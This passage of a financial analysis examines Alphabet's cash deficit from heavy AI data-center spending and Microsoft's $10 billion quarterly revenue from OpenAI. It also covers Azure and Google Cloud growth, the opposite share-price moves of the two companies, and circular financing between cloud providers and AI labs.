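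The deficit will probably widen in the fourth quarter. If operating cash flow stayed at $42.3 billion, free cash flow would be between −$21 billion and −$31 billion. Without the timing effects that reduced it, third-quarter operating cash flow would have been $59.7 billion, which is still less than the lowest spending that would meet the forecast. Unless Alphabet's cash from operations grows quickly, the company will have a deficit even in a quarter without fines or an inventory buildup.

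Alphabet's operating cash flow grew 13% in the first nine months of 2026 and totaled $180 billion over the latest twelve months. If it grows 13% from that total in 2027, it would reach about $203 billion. With capex of $300 billion, Alphabet would then need $97 billion from other sources, nearly twice what it received from its June share sale. It has savings and could borrow most of that amount, but borrowing that much every year would greatly increase its debt.

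### Investment or a bill for shareholders

Lango exaggerated in saying that Alphabet was now paying for AI "with shareholders' money instead of its own cash". Alphabet's cash from operations could cover 82% of its capex in the third quarter and 96% in the first nine months of the year. Lenders provided 70% of the outside money it raised in the quarter. The $12.4 billion of new shares was about 0.3% of a company then worth nearly $4 trillion, so it diluted existing shareholders very little.

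Alphabet bought back no shares in the first nine months of 2026. The cash that used to go to shareholders through buybacks now goes into data centers, and shareholders will get it back only if the data centers make enough money.

Lango still thought the spending was sensible. Lango did not doubt the demand and saw the difficulty as how to pay for it. Google Cloud's results support that view. Its quarterly operating income rose $7.5 billion from a year earlier, or $30 billion at an annual rate, and Alphabet's capex in the four quarters to June was $132 billion. If that capex produced all the extra profit, the return is about 23% a year after depreciation, much more than Alphabet pays to borrow.

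This calculation is rough, and the true return could be well above or below 23%. It overstates the return because some of the profit came from selling TPU systems and from older machines, and because Google Cloud doesn't bear the cost of Alphabet's general AI research. It also understates the return, because the spending included equipment for Search, YouTube and Alphabet's own models, and a lot of the equipment was not yet running. Still, the spending has clearly begun to produce profit.

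It is less clear that customers have ordered enough to justify Alphabet's future spending. In the third quarter its purchase commitments grew by $113 billion and its backlog by $48 billion. Google expects about $309 billion of revenue from its existing cloud contracts over the next two years, while capex of $300 billion a year would total $600 billion over a similar period. The contracts need not cover the full amount, because much of the equipment would serve Google's own products and it would last longer than two years. Still, Alphabet is building partly for customers it hopes to sign.

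In the meantime, the money has to come mainly from advertising. Google Services made 3.5 times as much operating income as Google Cloud in the third quarter, but growth in Search, its largest source of revenue, is slowing. Search revenue grew 19% in the first quarter of 2026, 17% in the second and 12% in the third, according to Gerut. If the slowdown continues, Alphabet will need more outside money to carry out the same plans, even if Google Cloud sells all the capacity it can build.

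## What Microsoft's $10 billion from OpenAI was

OpenAI accounted for $10 billion, or about 11%, of Microsoft's $92.3 billion in revenue from July to September 2026, as Bishop reported from the company's quarterly filing. The $10 billion consists of OpenAI's purchases of services, mainly computing on Azure, and its revenue-share payments. Microsoft described the same item in its *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report for the year to June, as revenue from "commercial arrangements with OpenAI, inclusive of revenue-sharing payments".

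None of this money came from owning OpenAI shares. Microsoft's stake produced a separate and much smaller amount, a gain of $207 million.

### The size of the customer

According to Bishop, OpenAI brought Microsoft more revenue than Xbox did, more than search and advertising, and more than Windows licenses for PCs and Surface devices combined. Microsoft reports these businesses in its Devices and Consumer division, which had revenue of $15.5 billion, down 3%. OpenAI brought in nearly two-thirds as much as the whole division.

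OpenAI's payments are also growing quickly. Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion from OpenAI in fiscal 2026, an average of $6.0 billion a quarter, so the latest quarter was about two-thirds above that average. At this rate, Microsoft would receive $40 billion a year, according to 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026). For the quarter to March 2026, Microsoft said that no customer provided more than 10% of its revenue. OpenAI has now passed that level, even if Microsoft rounded the $10 billion up from $9.5 billion.

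By a rough estimate, OpenAI accounted for nearly 40% of the year-over-year increase in Microsoft's total revenue. If OpenAI's payments rose by the same percentage every quarter and added up to $24.1 billion over fiscal 2026, they were about $4.3 billion in July to September 2025 and $8.1 billion in April to June 2026. The $10 billion for July to September 2026 would then be $5.7 billion more than a year earlier. Revenue from everyone else would have grown about 12%, compared with the 19% that Microsoft reported.

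The estimate depends on how OpenAI's payments were spread over fiscal 2026. If OpenAI instead paid $6.0 billion in each of the four quarters and then $10 billion in the next, it contributed about 27% of the increase, and revenue from everyone else grew 15%. That pattern is less likely, because OpenAI was using more computing throughout the year. Either way, OpenAI added several percentage points to Microsoft's growth.

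Very little of the $10 billion can have been Microsoft's own investment coming back. At the end of June, Microsoft had $1.1 billion left to pay of the $13.0 billion it had promised OpenAI. Unless Microsoft made a new commitment over the summer, at least $8.9 billion of the $10 billion had to come from OpenAI's customers, other investors or lenders.

### What the stake added to profit

The $207 million gain was 0.6% of Microsoft's net income of $36.6 billion, or 3 cents of its $4.92 in earnings per share. But the stake had caused a $3.1 billion loss a year earlier, and not having that loss again greatly increased profit growth. The table uses figures from Microsoft's October release.

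| $ million | July–September 2025 | July–September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net income without the stake (non-GAAP) | 30,833 | 36,422 | +5,589 (18%) |
| Effect of the stake | −3,086 | +207 | +3,293 |
| **Net income as reported (GAAP)** | **27,747** | **36,629** | **+8,882 (32%)** |

The change in the stake's effect produced 37% of the increase in reported profit, nearly all of it because of last year's loss. If the stake had added nothing this year, reported net income would still have risen 31%.

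The 18% figure is the better measure of how Microsoft's own business did. It slightly overstates that performance because it leaves out Microsoft's share of the losses that OpenAI's payments help cause. If Microsoft booked 24% of OpenAI's result, a $10 billion bill would reduce its income from the stake by $2.4 billion, but its actual accounting method could give a quite different figure.

Microsoft's next report will compare profit with the quarter to December 2025, which included a $7.6 billion gain from OpenAI. If profit without the stake grows 18% again and the stake adds nothing, reported net income will fall by about 5%, which would be as poor a measure of Microsoft's business as the 32% rise was.

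### Why a stake in a loss-making company produced a gain

Microsoft can record a gain on its stake even if OpenAI made no profit, because other things can also raise the book value of Microsoft's claim. The notes in Microsoft's annual report suggest several possible reasons for the small gain.

The most likely explanation is that OpenAI raised money from new investors. Microsoft's stake fell from about 25% in June to 24% in September, according to 24matins, which says the cause is unknown. If OpenAI sold new shares, Microsoft could have recorded another dilution gain, as it did in fiscal 2026.

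A share sale would not have had to be very large to offset Microsoft's share of OpenAI's losses. A fall in Microsoft's stake from 25% to 24% means the new shares made up about 4% of OpenAI. At OpenAI's October 2025 value of about $500 billion, selling them would have raised $20 billion. Microsoft's gain would be 24% of that, or $4.8 billion, minus the small part of OpenAI's older assets that it gave up. Under a simple percentage method, this would cancel Microsoft's share of a quarterly OpenAI loss of nearly $20 billion.

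These numbers are only an illustration. Both percentages are rounded, so the actual decline could have been much smaller or nearly twice as large. OpenAI may also have given some of the shares to employees, which would reduce Microsoft's percentage without bringing in any cash.

Timing could also have helped, since Microsoft may record OpenAI's results up to three months late. But it records important events, possibly including a large funding round, in the quarter they happen. If Microsoft treats OpenAI this way, it could have combined new investors' money from the summer with OpenAI's loss from the spring. Any larger loss from the summer would then appear in the next quarter.

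The rights Microsoft would have if OpenAI closed down may have protected it from some of the losses. Suppose an investor owns 25% of a company but is entitled to only the first $10 billion it distributes. If net assets fall from $60 billion to $50 billion, an ordinary 25% owner would book a loss of $2.5 billion. This investor would book no loss, because it would still get its $10 billion. Microsoft's rights are presumably more complicated.

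The $207 million may also include items besides the main stake. Microsoft described its gains and losses on OpenAI in fiscal 2026 as "primarily" from the equity-method investment, so other holdings or contracts contributed a little. The total is small enough that a minor item could have turned a loss on the main stake into an overall gain.

Microsoft's small losses on OpenAI probably aren't due to the equity-method rule that investors generally stop recording losses once they have written a stake down to zero. Microsoft recorded net gains of $10.0 billion on OpenAI at the end of 2025 and had no large losses afterwards. Its equity-method investments, of which OpenAI is probably by far the largest, stood at $12.0 billion in June, so it still had plenty left to write down.

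### How the two amounts get confused

Four amounts connected with OpenAI appear in reports about Microsoft, and two of them happen to be almost the same.

| Amount | What it was | Where Microsoft recorded it | Did it bring Microsoft cash? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion, July–September 2026 | OpenAI's purchases and revenue share | Revenue | Yes, when OpenAI pays |
| $207 million, July–September 2026 | Gain on the stake, after tax | Other income | No |
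| $10.0 billion, October–December 2025 | Gain on the stake, before tax, mostly from dilution | Other income | No |
| $135 billion, October 2025 | Estimated value of the whole stake | Mostly nowhere | No |

The $10 billion reported in October 2026 consists of payments that will recur for as long as OpenAI keeps using Microsoft's machines and paying for them. It is easy to confuse with the $10 billion Microsoft made from OpenAI at the end of 2025, which was largely a one-off gain.

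A reader who sees only the headlines could take the $10 billion for a profit on the shares, though both articles correctly describe it as revenue. Bishop's headline called it a "haul", and 24matins' headline used the French verb *rapporter*, which can mean either bringing in revenue or yielding a return on an investment.

In Microsoft's October release, the column that removes the stake's effect is headed "Impact from OpenAI", and a footnote explains that this covers only the investments. A reader who misses the footnote could make the opposite mistake and conclude that OpenAI contributed just $207 million to profit in total, when the actual contribution was probably in the billions. For the quarter to December 2025, Microsoft had used a clearer label, "Impact from investments in OpenAI".

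Microsoft's annual report also covers the payments and the stake together in one paragraph, which gives the size of the stake, the money invested, the revenue and the amount OpenAI owes. Microsoft got its revenue share as part of a partnership in which it promised OpenAI $13 billion, so an investor might reasonably count the payments as part of Microsoft's return on that money.

The revenue-share payments work more like a royalty than a return on Microsoft's shares in OpenAI. An author receives a royalty on every book sold without owning any of the publisher. Microsoft's stake shrank from about 27% to 24% between October 2025 and September 2026, but its revenue share stayed at the same percentage of OpenAI's sales.

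### Computing and the revenue share

Microsoft did not disclose how the $10 billion was split between Azure services and revenue share, according to 24matins. This matters because revenue share is much more profitable per dollar than selling computing.

#### How large the revenue share might be

The rate is widely reported as 20% of OpenAI's sales, although neither company has publicly confirmed it. *Microsoft Locks In 20% Of OpenAI's Revenue Until 2032* (Lahiri, 2026) reported this rate in February, citing The Information. The 2032 end date in the title was reported before the April amendment.

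Leaked documents give a rough idea of the amount. They showed that Microsoft received a net $865.8 million from the revenue share in the first nine months of 2025, or about $290 million a quarter, according to a TechCrunch report that 24matins cites. OpenAI paid more than that, because the net figure subtracts the revenue share Microsoft was paying OpenAI at the time. OpenAI has also grown a great deal since then.

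The other figure is OpenAI's forecast that it would pay more than $13 billion in revenue share across 2026 and 2027, mostly to Microsoft, according to Sacra's *OpenAI 20% Revenue Share to Microsoft*. That averages about $1.6 billion a quarter. The forecast seems to predate the April amendment, since Sacra still has the payments running through 2032, so it is a weak guide to a single quarter. But together with the leaked figure, it suggests a revenue share of perhaps $1 billion to $3 billion in the September quarter, which would leave $7 billion to $9 billion for Azure services.

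#### How profitable the computing might be

Microsoft doesn't publish a profit margin for OpenAI's computing either. The closest figures are for Intelligent Cloud, the division that contained Azure in fiscal 2026. Its *gross margin*, the percentage of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service, was 58%, but the division also sold server software, which costs little to copy. Intelligent Cloud's revenue grew by $31.5 billion over the year and its direct costs by $17.7 billion, so the gross margin on that added revenue was only 44%.

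Microsoft's gross margin on the computing it sells to OpenAI is probably below 44%. OpenAI rents mostly AI hardware, which is expensive, and a customer that has promised to spend $250 billion can demand a discount. The table shows Microsoft's gross profit on the $10 billion at different computing margins, assuming the revenue share costs nothing to collect.

| Revenue share, $ billion | OpenAI sales this implies at a 20% rate | Azure services | Gross profit if computing earns 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
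|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 9 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 4.6 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 10 | 8 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 15 | 7 | 3.0 | 4.4 | 5.8 | 7.2 |

The possible profit ranges from $1.0 billion to $7.2 billion, and it depends more on the computing margin than on how revenue is split between computing and the revenue share. With a revenue share of $2 billion, for example, raising the computing margin from 20% to 40% adds $1.6 billion of profit. Moving another $1 billion of revenue from computing to the revenue share adds $0.8 billion at a 20% margin, and less at higher margins.

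Even so, the revenue share could be a small part of the revenue and still provide most of the profit. If it was $2 billion and Microsoft's gross margin on computing was 20%, the revenue share made up a fifth of OpenAI's payments but more than half of Microsoft's gross profit on them.

OpenAI provides 11% of Microsoft's revenue but probably a smaller percentage of its gross profit. Microsoft's gross margin was 68% in fiscal 2026, which would mean $6.8 billion of gross profit on $10 billion of sales. If $2 billion of OpenAI's payments were revenue share, the other $8 billion, for computing, would need a 60% gross margin to match that. This is slightly more than Intelligent Cloud earned, even with all its software.

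But OpenAI almost certainly added much more to Microsoft's profit this quarter as a customer than through Microsoft's stake in it. In the least profitable case in the table, Microsoft sells the computing at cost and earns only a $1 billion revenue share. At Microsoft's 19% tax rate for fiscal 2026, that would leave about $0.8 billion after tax, roughly four times the gain on the stake. OpenAI would have contributed less as a customer than the stake did only if Microsoft sold the computing at a loss of more than about 8%.

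#### What could change the profit

The profit on computing also depends on how long the hardware lasts. Microsoft depreciates servers and network equipment over two to six years. Suppose it provides $8 billion of computing at a cost of $4.8 billion, for a margin of 40%, and $3 billion of that cost is depreciation on machines it expects to use for six years. If the machines last only four years, depreciation should have been $4.5 billion and the margin 21%. Microsoft's income from the revenue share doesn't depend on that estimate.

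The revenue share is temporary. If OpenAI paid $3 billion a quarter and the reported $38 billion cap applied only to payments from now on, OpenAI would reach the cap in a little over three years, or sooner if its sales grew. Microsoft would then have to earn all its profit on OpenAI's payments from computing, so $10 billion of quarterly revenue from OpenAI could produce very different profits before and after the cap is reached.

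### What OpenAI still owed

Microsoft had not yet received all of the $10 billion in cash. OpenAI owed it $7.2 billion at the end of September 2026, up from $6.0 billion at the end of June, according to 24matins. The June amount matches the one in Microsoft's annual report. Microsoft has already counted these unpaid amounts, called *receivables*, as revenue, so they are not extra income.

The two balances imply that OpenAI paid about $8.8 billion during the quarter. It owed $6.0 billion at the start, added another $10 billion and owed $7.2 billion at the end. This estimate assumes that Microsoft didn't write off any of the debt and that taxes and advance payments were small.

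OpenAI was probably paying Microsoft about as quickly in September as in June. The amount it owed rose by $1.2 billion, or 20%, over the quarter. If its bills grew at the steady rate estimated above, they rose about 24%, from $8.1 billion to $10 billion. At the end of September OpenAI owed about 66 days' worth of purchases, compared with roughly 68 days' worth in June. A receivable rises when a customer buys more, so the increase doesn't show that OpenAI is struggling to pay.

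The 66 days are slightly more than the 30 to 60 days Microsoft usually allows for payment, but OpenAI wasn't necessarily late, because Microsoft can record revenue and the matching receivable before it sends a bill. If it bills for each month's computing at the end of the month, for example, OpenAI could owe for several weeks of unbilled purchases on top of bills that aren't due yet. OpenAI also probably bought more in September than in July, which would make the balance at the end of the quarter high compared with purchases over the whole quarter.

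Some of the debt might not be due for years. Lahiri reported that OpenAI would make some of its revenue-share payments in later years under the October 2025 agreement. If Microsoft records that revenue when OpenAI makes its sales but collects the money much later, the receivable could keep growing even if OpenAI paid every bill on time. There is little sign of this so far, since the receivable seems to have grown no faster than the revenue. A receivable that grew much faster than revenue for several quarters would be a better warning of trouble. If OpenAI fell a month behind on all its payments, for instance, the balance would rise by more than $3 billion.

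The receivable also doesn't show where OpenAI gets its cash. A company with growing losses can pay its bills on time with money from new investors, and its suppliers' accounts would look healthy until those investors stopped funding it. The receivable doesn't measure Microsoft's full risk either. If OpenAI never paid the $7.2 billion, Microsoft would lose less than a sixth of one quarter's operating income. It could lose much more on the data centers it is building and leasing to fill the rest of OpenAI's $250 billion order, if OpenAI couldn't pay for them and Microsoft couldn't find other customers.

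## Azure's growth and the opposite moves in the two share prices

Microsoft published Azure's quarterly revenue in dollars for the first time, reporting $33.2 billion. Growth rose to 48%, from 43% in the previous quarter, according to the Chinese market report *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (格隆汇, 2026). Analysts had expected revenue of $32.3 billion (Wheatley, *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat*, 2026). In July Microsoft had forecast growth of about 45% (EconoTimes, *Microsoft Posts 19% Revenue Growth as Azure Expands 48%*, 2026).

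### Where Azure's growth came from

In Microsoft's *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Amy Hood gave two main reasons for the strong quarter. Engineers got more work out of the chips Microsoft already had, and customers paid more per token than the company had expected. Much of the freed capacity went to Foundry, a service for building software on AI models. Foundry's revenue more than tripled in a year.

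This kind of growth is very profitable because Microsoft sells more computing without buying more machines. But Hood said that it is hard to predict how much engineering gains will add in any one quarter, and that the next quarter's forecast depends on finding more of them.

Microsoft forecast that Azure would grow 49% to 50% in the October to December quarter, at constant exchange rates. Karl Keirstead of UBS called this one of the key numbers of the call and asked what was behind it, suggesting "probably OpenAI strength" as one factor. Hood discussed efficiency and token prices in her answer, but not OpenAI's own purchases.

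OpenAI's purchases probably contributed a lot to Azure's growth. If OpenAI's payments to Microsoft rose from about $4.3 billion to $10 billion, as estimated above, and 80% of them were for Azure in both years, then OpenAI bought $8 billion of Azure services in the latest quarter, about a quarter of Azure's revenue. Azure's sales to everyone else would have grown about 33%.

Nadella told analysts that having four customers who buy a lot of capacity is "not a business as far as I'm concerned" and that Microsoft wanted a broad range of customers. On this estimate, Microsoft has a large and fast-growing business with ordinary customers, but a single AI company raised Azure's growth rate from the thirties to the high forties.

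Azure's growth also lowers Microsoft's average profit margin, because computing costs more to provide than office software. The gross margin of Microsoft Cloud fell to 66%, and Hood expects about 65% next quarter.

### Backlog and new orders

Microsoft's commercial backlog rose 73% in a year to $677 billion, mostly because of contracts signed before the summer. Its commercial bookings, the value of contracts signed during the quarter, fell 12%.

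OpenAI placed its $250 billion Azure order in October 2025, a few weeks after the quarter Microsoft uses for comparison. Even if OpenAI has used $30 billion of that order, the rest accounts for about three-quarters of the $285 billion increase in Microsoft's backlog. The backlog fell from $678 billion in June to $677 billion, so new contracts over the summer roughly replaced the contracted revenue that Microsoft earned.

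Hood attributed the fall in bookings to unusually large Azure commitments a year earlier. Another large Azure commitment this quarter made up part of the difference. Next quarter's bookings will almost certainly fall by far more than 12%, because they will be compared with the quarter to December 2025, which included OpenAI's order. Hood warned that the bookings growth rate had become "less indicative of underlying sales execution".

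Microsoft expects to turn roughly 30% of the backlog, about $200 billion, into revenue within twelve months. That part grew 29% in a year, about as fast as Microsoft Cloud's sales, which rose 30%. The part due later grew 98%, so the backlog's 73% growth mostly reflects contracts for later years.

### Why Microsoft spent less than it had forecast

Microsoft's capital expenditure of $45.2 billion fell short of its forecast of more than $50 billion, as Bishop noted. Hood explained that some computing capacity Microsoft rents from other companies had arrived late.

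If such a rental is a finance lease, its full value counts toward capex when the lease begins. A $5 billion lease that begins in January instead of September lowers the September quarter's capex by $5 billion. The table shows how total capex relates to the cash Microsoft paid. The fourth line is calculated by subtraction.

| $ billion | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Capital expenditure, including finance leases | 45.2 |
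| Finance leases that began in the quarter | −7.4 |
| **Equipment and buildings bought outright** | **37.8** |
| Timing of payments and other differences | +1.6 |
| **Cash paid for property and equipment** | **39.4** |
| Operating cash flow | 58.0 |
| **Free cash flow** | **18.6** |

Microsoft's capex exceeded its cash spending by $5.8 billion. Leases alone would have made the gap $7.4 billion, so Microsoft was probably also paying for equipment it had received in earlier quarters.

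But late leases can't explain all the good news about cash. 格隆汇 reports that the $39.4 billion was 14.3% below analysts' forecasts, which means they expected about $46 billion. Either Microsoft bought less equipment outright than analysts predicted, or analysts had assumed it would lease less and buy more.

Free cash flow was positive but much lower than the year before. Operating cash flow rose 29% while cash capital expenditure more than doubled, so free cash flow must have been at least $25 billion a year earlier.

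Roughly three-quarters of the capex, about $34 billion, went on short-lived equipment, mainly processors and AI chips. High memory and storage prices raised the total. Microsoft could cut this spending fairly quickly if demand weakened, since it wouldn't be left with half-finished buildings. But it has to replace the chips within a few years to keep the same revenue, and they add to depreciation much faster than buildings do. Spread over six years, $34 billion adds $1.4 billion of depreciation a quarter.

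The spending has been delayed, but Microsoft hasn't canceled it. Hood forecast capex of more than $50 billion for October to December, which would bring the calendar 2026 total to about $170 billion. The July forecast was about $175 billion, according to Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*. Hood expects spending to accelerate from January to June 2027, partly because the delayed capacity will arrive then. Microsoft still expects positive free cash flow for the fiscal year, though Hood said it would use other funding when the options looked attractive.

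Microsoft's cash capex was 43% of revenue, slightly more than Alphabet's 40%, but its free cash flow was positive because its operations brought in 63 cents of cash for every dollar of revenue. Alphabet's operations brought in 33 cents, and would have brought in only 47 cents without the timing effects that hurt it this quarter.

### Azure and Google Cloud compared

| July–September 2026 | Azure | Google Cloud |
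|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $33.2 billion | $30.7 billion |
| Revenue analysts expected | $32.3 billion | $28.8 billion |
| Growth on a year earlier | 48% | 103% |
| Revenue added over the year | $10.8 billion | $15.5 billion |
| Operating margin | 53% for Agents and Infra, the division that contains Azure | 36.2% |
| Backlog | $677 billion for all Microsoft's commercial contracts | $561 billion |
| Office software | Excluded | Included |

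Only the first four rows are close to like-for-like. Agents and Infra combines Azure with Microsoft 365 and other business software, so its 53% margin is a poor guide to Azure's own. Microsoft's backlog also includes contracts for office software. The broader Microsoft Cloud figure of $63.9 billion isn't comparable with Google Cloud's total either, because office subscriptions make up a far larger share of it than they can of Google Cloud's.

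Excluding TPU systems would lower Google Cloud's growth, to 89% if those systems brought in $2 billion. Excluding Google's office software would probably raise it again, since office subscriptions rarely grow as fast as AI computing. With either adjustment, Google Cloud probably still grew much faster than Azure, from a smaller base, and added more dollars of revenue.

Alphabet and Microsoft both say demand exceeds what they can supply, so their growth depends heavily on how quickly each adds machines and how many it keeps for its own products. A difference in their growth therefore doesn't prove that customers prefer Google.

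### How the shares moved

The two share prices moved in opposite directions for only one evening.

| | After hours, 28 October | Close, 29 October |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Down about 10% to 11% | Down 12.64% |
| Microsoft | Up about 3% to 6% | Slightly down |

Reports of Microsoft's evening gain differ because they give the share price at different times. Herrera and Wheatley report a gain of about 4%. 格隆汇 reports a jump of nearly 6% that shrank to just over 3%, and 陆 (2026) gives 2.9% in *微软最新财报出炉*. Microsoft had lost the whole gain by the next day's close and "edged lower", according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks fall as Alphabet tumble reignites AI spending worries* (2026).

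Alphabet's Class A shares closed at $283.82, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026). They fell about $41 each, or roughly $500 billion for the whole company. Gerut's figure of more than $280 billion for the evening's loss is too low for an 11% fall in a company worth nearly $4 trillion. Investors who had paid about $355 a share in Alphabet's June sale were down 20%.

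This was the worst day for Alphabet's shares in more than 20 years, according to the Associated Press' *Alphabet’s stock has worst day in over 20 years* (2026). Four out of five companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose that day, though the index slipped 0.3%. The Nasdaq Composite, which has more technology companies, fell 1.38%. Microsoft's shares therefore did better than many technology shares, but they ended the day no higher.

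### Explanations for Alphabet's fall

MK reported in *Google's Alphabet posts first revenue and profit miss in four years* that Alphabet had missed analysts' forecasts for both revenue and profit for the first time in nearly four years. Analysts disagreed about which part of the report hurt Alphabet's shares.

#### Slower growth in Search

Google's Search revenue rose 12% to $63.4 billion. Analysts had expected 15%, which would have brought in about $1.7 billion more. Google Cloud beat its forecast by $1.9 billion, so in revenue alone the two surprises roughly canceled out.

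Investors evidently didn't weigh the cloud and Search results equally. David Wagner, a portfolio manager at Aptus Capital Advisors, wrote that Google Cloud had done its job and "the problem is everything else", and that investors feared AI would take business from Search. Dan Ives of Yorkville Ives disagreed and argued that the cloud result mattered more than a lighter Search number. Wagner's concern matters because Search brings in about twice as much revenue as Google Cloud, and advertising profits pay for most of the data centers.

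The slowdown came even though Pichai said that the number of queries, including commercial ones, was growing at its fastest rate in five years. Google explained that AI Mode, its chatbot-style version of Search, earns less from advertising for now. Queries there are three times as long on average, according to MarketWatch's *Why Alphabet's stock could see its worst drop in years* (2026). Exchange rates also affected Search revenue, but Google did not say how much either factor cost.

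Nick Jones, an analyst at BNP Paribas, thought the results had revived a different fear, that ChatGPT or Meta's Muse agent was taking business from Google. If AI agents do most of people's browsing and shopping, fewer people will see Google's ads. The quarter's figures fit Google's explanation better, since queries wouldn't normally grow faster at a company that was losing users. But this is only mildly reassuring, because Google could keep all its users and still have slower advertising growth if AI Mode keeps earning less per query and people keep moving to it.

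#### Higher hopes for cloud

Investors may also have been hoping for more than the published forecasts. Google Cloud's 103% growth was the best part of the report, and it easily beat the growth of about 90% implied by the expected revenue of $28.8 billion. But Mark Shmulik, an analyst at Bernstein, wrote that institutional investors had been aiming for more than 115%. That would have taken about $32.6 billion of revenue, $1.9 billion more than Google Cloud reported.

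#### Negative free cash flow

Ryan Lee of the investment firm Direxion called the results a "bad combination" because Alphabet was burning cash without enough growth in its core business to make up for it. Lango also thought investors were reacting to how Alphabet was paying for its data centers.

The deficit was more than three times what analysts had forecast because a European fine and a buildup of inventory had reduced operating cash flow. Investors who read the accounts carefully would have treated much of the extra deficit as temporary, but those trading within minutes of the release may not have had time to do so.

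#### Spending in 2027

Ashkenazi's warning about higher capex in 2027 matters a great deal for Alphabet's finances but is a weak explanation for the size of the fall. Investors had heard much the same in April and July, and the warning included no new figure.

The paper loss on shares is an even weaker explanation. Alphabet attributed it to SpaceX, according to MarketWatch, and SpaceX's shares trade publicly, so investors could see the price fall during the summer and estimate the effect on Alphabet's profit.

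The slowdown in search advertising was probably the largest piece of bad news that investors could not have known in advance and could not easily dismiss as temporary. The cash deficit made it more worrying, because the company was already relying on outside money.

### Explanations for Microsoft's rise

An analyst at World Trade Securities, quoted by 格隆汇, said that Microsoft had ended the debate over AI spending by combining faster growth and higher profit with lower spending than expected. The points about growth and profit are fair, but spending was lower because capacity is arriving late. Microsoft will still have to pay for that capacity, and it can't rent it to waiting customers until it arrives.

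Spending below forecast also can't by itself explain why the two share prices moved in opposite directions. Alphabet spent less than analysts expected too, and its shares had their worst day in two decades. Azure's growth and Microsoft's positive free cash flow are more plausible reasons for the evening's gain, which didn't last through a full day of trading.

### What a one-day price move can show

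A share price reflects everything investors believe about a company's future. On 28 October they learned about Search, cloud growth, cash and spending plans at the same time, so the price shows their combined reaction.

A simple formula shows why very different beliefs can produce the same fall. If a company's yearly payout to shareholders grows at a steady rate forever, its shares are worth

value = next year's payout ÷ (required return − growth rate)

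where the required return is what investors demand for holding the shares. Suppose investors require 9% a year and expect growth of 5%. The shares are worth 25 times next year's payout. If they lower their growth forecast to 4.5%, perhaps because of Search, the value falls to about 22 times the payout, a drop of 11%. If they keep the growth forecast but require 9.5%, perhaps because heavy borrowing makes the company riskier, the value falls by the same 11%. Nothing in the price reveals which of the two happened.

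The formula is far too simple for Alphabet, but it shows how sensitive a valuation is to the long-term forecast. Reasonable investors can easily disagree by half a percentage point, and that difference is enough to change the company's market value by hundreds of billions of dollars.

The comparison with Microsoft doesn't isolate the cause either, because the companies differed in cash flow, dependence on advertising and how their results compared with forecasts. Analysts' changes to their Alphabet forecasts over the following weeks would be more informative. Large cuts to expected Search revenue would support Wagner's reading, while unchanged Search forecasts and higher estimates of borrowing would support Lango's.

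A fall in the share price also reflects investors' judgment about value, which can be wrong. Even if every seller on 29 October was worried about data centers, their worry wouldn't show that the data centers will lose money.

### Meta and Amazon

Meta had reported the week before, and its shares also fell. It said its capital expenditure for 2026 would be as much as $145 billion. Herrera writes that the cash Meta had on hand "had turned negative", presumably meaning its free cash flow. 格隆汇 reports that free cash flow had turned negative at both Meta and Google and that both were selling new shares to raise money.

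Alphabet and Meta both had negative free cash flow, and their shares fell after their reports. Microsoft's free cash flow was positive, and its shares barely moved. Alphabet and Meta also get most of their revenue from advertising, unlike Microsoft, so three companies are too few to tell whether investors were worried about cash or about what AI will do to advertising.

Meta also lacks a cloud business on the scale of Azure or Google Cloud. It uses its data centers mostly for its own apps and AI models, so it can't show investors a large backlog of customer orders for computing. It has to earn back its spending through more advertising or new products. Alphabet's spending is easier to defend than Meta's in that respect.

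Amazon reported after the market closed on 29 October, so its results didn't affect that day's prices, though its shares fell ahead of the report. Herrera puts the combined 2026 capex expected from Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta at more than $700 billion. Subtracting $200 billion for Alphabet, $170 billion for Microsoft and $145 billion for Meta leaves at least $185 billion for Amazon. That would put Amazon ahead of Microsoft and close to Alphabet, although the companies don't all treat leases the same way in these totals.

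## Whether AI companies can pay for the computing they have ordered

Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet are counting on two young companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, to pay for a good part of what they are building. The unfilled part of OpenAI's Azure order probably makes up about a third of Microsoft's backlog. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic's commitments equal about a fifth of Google Cloud's backlog and 19% of the backlog at Amazon's cloud business. Both AI companies spend heavily and have relied on investors, including the cloud companies themselves.

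OpenAI's finances are tighter. Its revenue in the third quarter was $10 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*), and Microsoft recorded $10 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the same three months. OpenAI's bill from Microsoft was therefore about as large as its entire revenue, before it paid its staff or other suppliers.

### How an investment becomes cloud revenue

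In *circular financing*, a supplier invests in a customer or lends it money, and the customer spends the money on the supplier's products. In November 2025, for example, Microsoft promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which committed to spend $30 billion on Azure, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

The table shows what happens to one dollar of such an investment if a dollar of computing costs Microsoft 60 cents to provide and new investors later pay twice as much for Anthropic's shares.

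| Step | Microsoft's cash | Microsoft's stake | Revenue so far | Pre-tax profit so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft buys $1 of new Anthropic shares | −$1.00 | $1.00 | $0 | $0 |
| Anthropic spends the $1 on Azure | −$0.60 | $1.00 | $1.00 | $0.40 |
| New investors pay twice the share price | −$0.60 | $2.00 | $1.00 | $1.40 |

Microsoft reports $1 of sales and $1.40 of profit, but has 60 cents less cash than it started with. This isn't improper, because Anthropic did use the machines and Microsoft in effect traded 60 cents' worth of computing for shares. Whether it was a good trade depends on what the shares turn out to be worth.

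If Anthropic failed, Microsoft would have to write off its stake, but the loss would appear in "other income", perhaps years later. The Azure revenue funded by that investment would stay in the accounts, so cloud growth looks the same at first whether the investment was good or bad.

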